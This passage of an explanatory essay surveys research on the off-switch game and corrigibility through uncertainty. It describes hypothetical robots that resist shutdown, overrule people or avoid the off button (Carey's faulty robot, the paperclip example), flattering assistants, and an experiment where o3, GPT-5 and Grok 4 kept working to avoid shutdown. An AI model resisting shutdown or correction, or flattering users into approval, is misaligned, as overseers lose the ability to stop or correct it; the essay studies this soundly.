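One proposal for keeping AI systems under human control is to make them unsure of what people want. An AI that aims to satisfy someone's preferences, but isn't sure exactly what they are, can gain by letting that person stop it, because she will usually do so only when it is about to do something she doesn't want. The argument mainly assumes that the AI's uncertainty matches its real chance of being wrong, and that the person's decision about whether to stop it reflects what she wants. Deployed feeds and assistants often fail to meet one of these assumptions. But nobody designed them to defer this way, so their failures test the assumptions and not the full proposal.

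### The off-switch game

The proposal grew out of research on assistance games, in which a human and an AI, usually called the robot, both pursue the human's objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states the defining condition that only the human knows this objective at first. The robot has to learn about it from what the human does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the question of control to a single decision by a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U and has only a probability for each possible value. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

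Suppose the human always chooses correctly. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. A robot that doesn't wait has to decide from the average value, E[U], and gets at best max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is therefore:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain can't be negative. If E[U] is positive, the gain equals the chance that U is negative times the average loss when it is. That is the harm the human would prevent on average. When only one loss is possible, comparing this gain with the burden of asking a question gives the rule for acting or asking described earlier.

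If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

E[max(U, 0)] = μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at μ/σ, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives 1.40, so deferring gains 0.40 over acting at once. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.2, deferring gains about 0.00000001. If asking a question loses 0.01, the robot with the larger standard deviation asks and the other acts at once.

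The second robot's decision is sensible if its confidence is justified. But suppose its evidence supports a standard deviation of 2. The chance of harm is then 31%, but the robot puts it at about 3 in 10 million. By acting, it gives up a net gain of 0.39, and its calculation does not show the loss.

Designers can't avoid this by making every robot extremely unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what its evidence supported. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but reduced its value to the human, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

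### When the human makes mistakes

If waiting does no harm and the human never errs, even a completely certain robot loses nothing by deferring. Confidence matters more once the human can make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), so she errs mostly when little is at stake. If β is 1, she stops an action worth 1 about 27% of the time. The table shows what a robot gains by deferring to her when its belief about the action's value has a mean of 1.

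| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain if the human never errs | Gain if she errs (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.00003% | 0.00000001 | −0.26 |

Only the least certain robot still gains by asking. The others estimate that they would do better acting alone, even if asking carried no penalty. Acting alone is sometimes right. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the same calculation can lead an overconfident robot to overrule a competent adult.

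Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the bell curve and allowed any belief and any pattern of human error. Their result implies that deferring beats acting when:

P(harmful) × P(she stops it) × average harm > P(good) × P(she wrongly stops it) × average benefit

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Deferring to a human is better than acting without her if she judges correctly more than 64% of the time. If the robot wrongly puts the chance of a good result at 99%, it will defer only if she is right more than 95% of the time. It will therefore not defer to someone who is right 80% of the time, even though deferring would be better.

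#### Where the uncertainty comes from

In these models the robot has its uncertainty from the start, whereas a real system would have to learn it from data. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the robot a set of choices, from which it estimates what she values. The robot then acts, does nothing or defers to her. If she sometimes errs and the robot has no uncertainty, deferring is never its best option. If communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to a human who never errs.

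They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her values never deferred. Robots that kept a range of estimates sometimes did, and the three methods used to approximate that range gave similar results.

The preference models used to train assistants typically resemble the first robot, even though they produce probabilities. A predicted 70% chance that someone will choose a reply describes how often people choose it, given the model's scores, but not how uncertain those scores are. Disagreement between separately trained preference models, which Anthropic measured in 2022, is closer to the uncertainty that the off-switch game requires.

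The way developers collect comparisons can also make people look less reliable than they are. Someone who finds two options incomparable but has to pick one may pick differently the next time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a robot will treat such reversals as irrational. The robot would then have less reason to defer to that person. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would avoid the mistake if the robot's model can represent that answer.

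#### When the human lacks information

Even a human who makes no mistakes may not know everything the AI knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an AI that helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has is old or modern. Each combination is equally likely.

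| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. She does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The average over all four cases is then 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best policy, the AI therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational human half the time.

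If the AI could tell the human everything it had observed, it could always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the best policy defer less. This matters for recommenders because they score far more items than they could describe to a user.

### Obedience falls as the robot learns

A robot that infers preferences will sometimes disobey a direct order, which can benefit the person who gave it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a human who gives an order at every step, sometimes the wrong one. They prove that a robot that has a correct model and acts on its best estimate of her preferences does better on average than one that always obeys. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were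 best for her.

When the simulated robot's model left out some of the things the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When the model included irrelevant things, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still eventually learned the person's preferences. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

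They also propose a trial period. For a set number of rounds, the robot obeys every order and checks whether each one, taken alone, is consistent with its model of what she might want. If many are not, the model is probably wrong and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this rule improved results when the model left things out and did not worsen long-run results when it left nothing out.

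### If the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the case for deference assumes the designers have made no serious mistakes. ("CIRL" is an earlier name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows the value of θ, but the robot thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely.

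In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54, so it chooses that option whatever the human orders. Half the time θ is 1 and the result is a loss of 50. These losses occur in 5% of all cases and lower the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

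The faulty robot is still unsure about θ, but its uncertainty is useless because neither answer would change its decision. A robot has a reason to ask only if it thinks the answer could show that its plan is bad, and a wrong model can rule that out in advance. The earlier example of the eye-catching picture shows how ordinary data can lead to the same result without any programming error.

One reply is to start with a broader range of possibilities, so that the model never rules out the truth. The recommendation to include extra features takes this approach. Carey answers that reasoning over every possible set of values is computationally intractable, so designers will have to take shortcuts. A system designed to account for some kinds of mistake will still resist correction when it makes another kind.

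The trial period has a similar limit. It can detect a model that doesn't fit the human's orders, but not one that fits them and is still wrong about what she wants. As described earlier, behaviour alone can't reveal that mistake.

### If the robot has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls a related objection the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that defers because the human knows more will stop deferring once it has learned what it can from her. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an AI that has three theories of what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI begins making blue paperclips, its programmer runs for the off switch.

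The AI now rules out blue paperclips and considers the other two theories equally likely. If it guesses, or makes half of each, it can expect 50% of the possible value. If humans left to themselves would achieve 60%, it should let them switch it off. But if it could resist being switched off, find out which they want and make only that, it could expect nearly 100%. If humans in fact want neither paperclips nor staples, this plan would be a disaster.

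Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out this limitation themselves in 2016. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. They noted that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed to know and decide for itself.

In several replies published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell argued that a robot that starts with a weak prior, meaning one that leaves many possibilities open, should never become certain of something false. While it can still learn, it will act cautiously and ask permission. It would have a reason to ask even before continuing to observe, because a human might not allow that either, for example if the robot were blocking a railway line. He also argued that if the robot's final estimate were only 0.1% off, people would still get 99.9% of what they could have had.

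Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops asking when it expects to lose more by asking than it would gain from the answer, which can happen well before it is certain. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in the meantime. He expects any learning rule people now know how to write down to end up far from human values.

Russell's 0.1% measures the value lost after the robot has pursued its estimate as hard as it can. Yudkowsky doubts that this loss would be small, because a small error in an estimate of someone's values can lead to very different choices. Astral Codex Ten concludes that they disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

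The theory and field evidence support part of Russell's position and part of Yudkowsky's. A robot that kept every explanation of human behaviour open would stay uncertain, as Russell wants. But it would have no reason to ask about uncertainty that no answer can reduce, and Yudkowsky expects it to act on the average of the remaining possibilities. However, people's tastes change, so a robot with a good model of that change would keep having new questions to ask. A robot is therefore less likely to stay fully updated than the paperclip example suggests.

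### If the human's answer is misleading

In the off-switch game, the human's answer is evidence of what is good for her. The sycophancy experiments give reason to doubt this assumption, because an assistant can influence the answer by how it presents a proposal.

Suppose an assistant drafts an angry message for a user and estimates a 70% chance that sending it would serve her well. It asks her whether to send it, assuming that people approve 90% of good messages and 10% of bad ones. She says yes, and its estimate rises to 95%. But if the draft flatters her so much that she would approve it 90% of the time whether it was good or bad, her answer contains no information. The chance is still 70%, so asking has made the assistant more confident but no more accurate.

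An advantage of assistance games is that the robot gains nothing when the human approves an action by mistake. Its objective is the human's real benefit, so it has no incentive to flatter her, unlike an assistant that earns reward from ratings. If its model includes the effects of flattery, it can also give less weight to approval that results from flattery.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, when the robot's belief is normally distributed, deferring can help only if the human is on average more likely to approve of an action when it is better for her. In the example, her approval doesn't depend on how good the action is for her. A robot that knew this would avoid false confidence, but it would also have no reason to ask her, and might then send the message on its own 70% estimate.

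It could instead seek a more considered answer by giving her a neutral summary of the draft or asking her again the next morning. Claude's usage records suggest that experience can correct a misleading first answer. That helps with decisions people make repeatedly, but it comes too late for a message already sent.

### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

If uncertainty is an unreliable reason to defer, designers could require deference directly. In Carey's example, hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders solves the immediate problem. The human orders the safe option and then a shutdown. Her payoff is 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will, if it can, avoid the situation in which she would press the button, and her average payoff becomes negative again.

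Rewarding the robot for shutting down is also unreliable. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts itself down. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expects from continuing, a trivial benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

Other proposals change the structure of the robot's preferences. Benavoli and colleagues give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no gain on the task can justify ignoring it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also uses separate rewards in a strict order, with safety ahead of the task. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between being shut down early and late. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lets an agent use rewards to learn when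 to act and when to ask.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is sceptical of how much the existing arguments show about shutdown, which Astral Codex Ten and others treat as a hard problem. He compares an obedient agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent can prefer to continue and also prefer to stop if asked. He also argues that the technical solutions reduce performance, and that their supporters have not shown that this loss is justified.

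Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 often kept working when the next step would shut them down. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2% or less in the two OpenAI models but only to 72% in Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. This suggests clear instructions can produce deference without any uncertainty about human preferences, at least in a simple, low-stakes test.

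These methods would protect people from some of the consequences of overconfidence, because a robot could be completely wrong about what someone wants and still stop when told. But the person would have to notice the problem first, and a user who enjoys flattery or believes an assistant's false story has no reason to tell it to stop.

### Which findings bear on which premise

The evidence from deployed systems and controlled tests bears on the two premises in different ways.

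| Premise | Finding | What it means for a deferring agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is unsure when it should be | Untuned language models were almost as confident in wrong predictions of readers' reactions as in right ones | It would not know when to ask |
| | Microsoft's relevance scores were accurate until filters selected which ads remained | Its doubt could disappear before the point of decision |
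| | Assistants often acted on preferences they could recognise as doubtful | It needs to use its doubt, not just detect it |
| | Training on readers' reactions nearly eliminated the calibration error | The premise can hold for a recorded signal |
| The answer reflects what the person wants | Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs | A yes may be a reason for less confidence than it seems |
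| | People checked an assistant's answers less carefully after it had asked them questions | Asking can weaken later oversight |
| | Correcting a system's plainly worded inferences improved its predictions | Some kinds of answer are informative |

The ChatGPT update of 2025 belongs mainly with the second premise, because OpenAI had consulted users and their approval was misleading.

Underconfidence also matters. The Alibaba model that predicted too few clicks would make a poor deferring agent because it would wrongly judge good options not worth proposing. In the off-switch game, a robot that expects an action to be harmful chooses between deferring and doing nothing. If it is too sure of the harm, it won't propose the action, and the human can't approve it.

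Some failures occur before either premise applies. Twitter's ranking system, for example, had no estimate of the probability that its weights for replies and likes were wrong. An agent can't weigh the value of asking about something its designers fixed in advance. The off-switch game requires uncertainty about the objective itself, which calibrated forecasts of replies and likes do not provide.

An assistant that books the wrong hotel without asking may still cancel it when told to. The tests of clarification are therefore better evidence of whether systems ask in time than of whether they would let people stop them. The experiment with TikTok's "Not Interested" button, whose effect did not always last, is closer to a test of correction.

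### What deployed systems cannot test

A feed that ranks posts by engagement doesn't propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. An assistant trained with a preference model usually treats the model's score as its goal, whereas a robot in an assistance game treats approval as evidence about a goal it can't observe directly.

Even the newer theory assumes better feedback than most products get. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that interacts with a human over many rounds and observes the actual reward after each one. A feed gets a click instead, and a chatbot might get a thumbs-up.

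The prototype in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a working version. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve the result. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

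On a set of household tasks, the prototype satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant that researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked only about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test of ambiguous questions, it took into account that asking often had no benefit if users could easily correct an answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well and asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason.

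This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can use uncertainty to decide when to ask. However, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated the users with language models and gave each one a definite intent, so the experiment could not show what happens when a question influences the answer or when someone later regrets saying yes.
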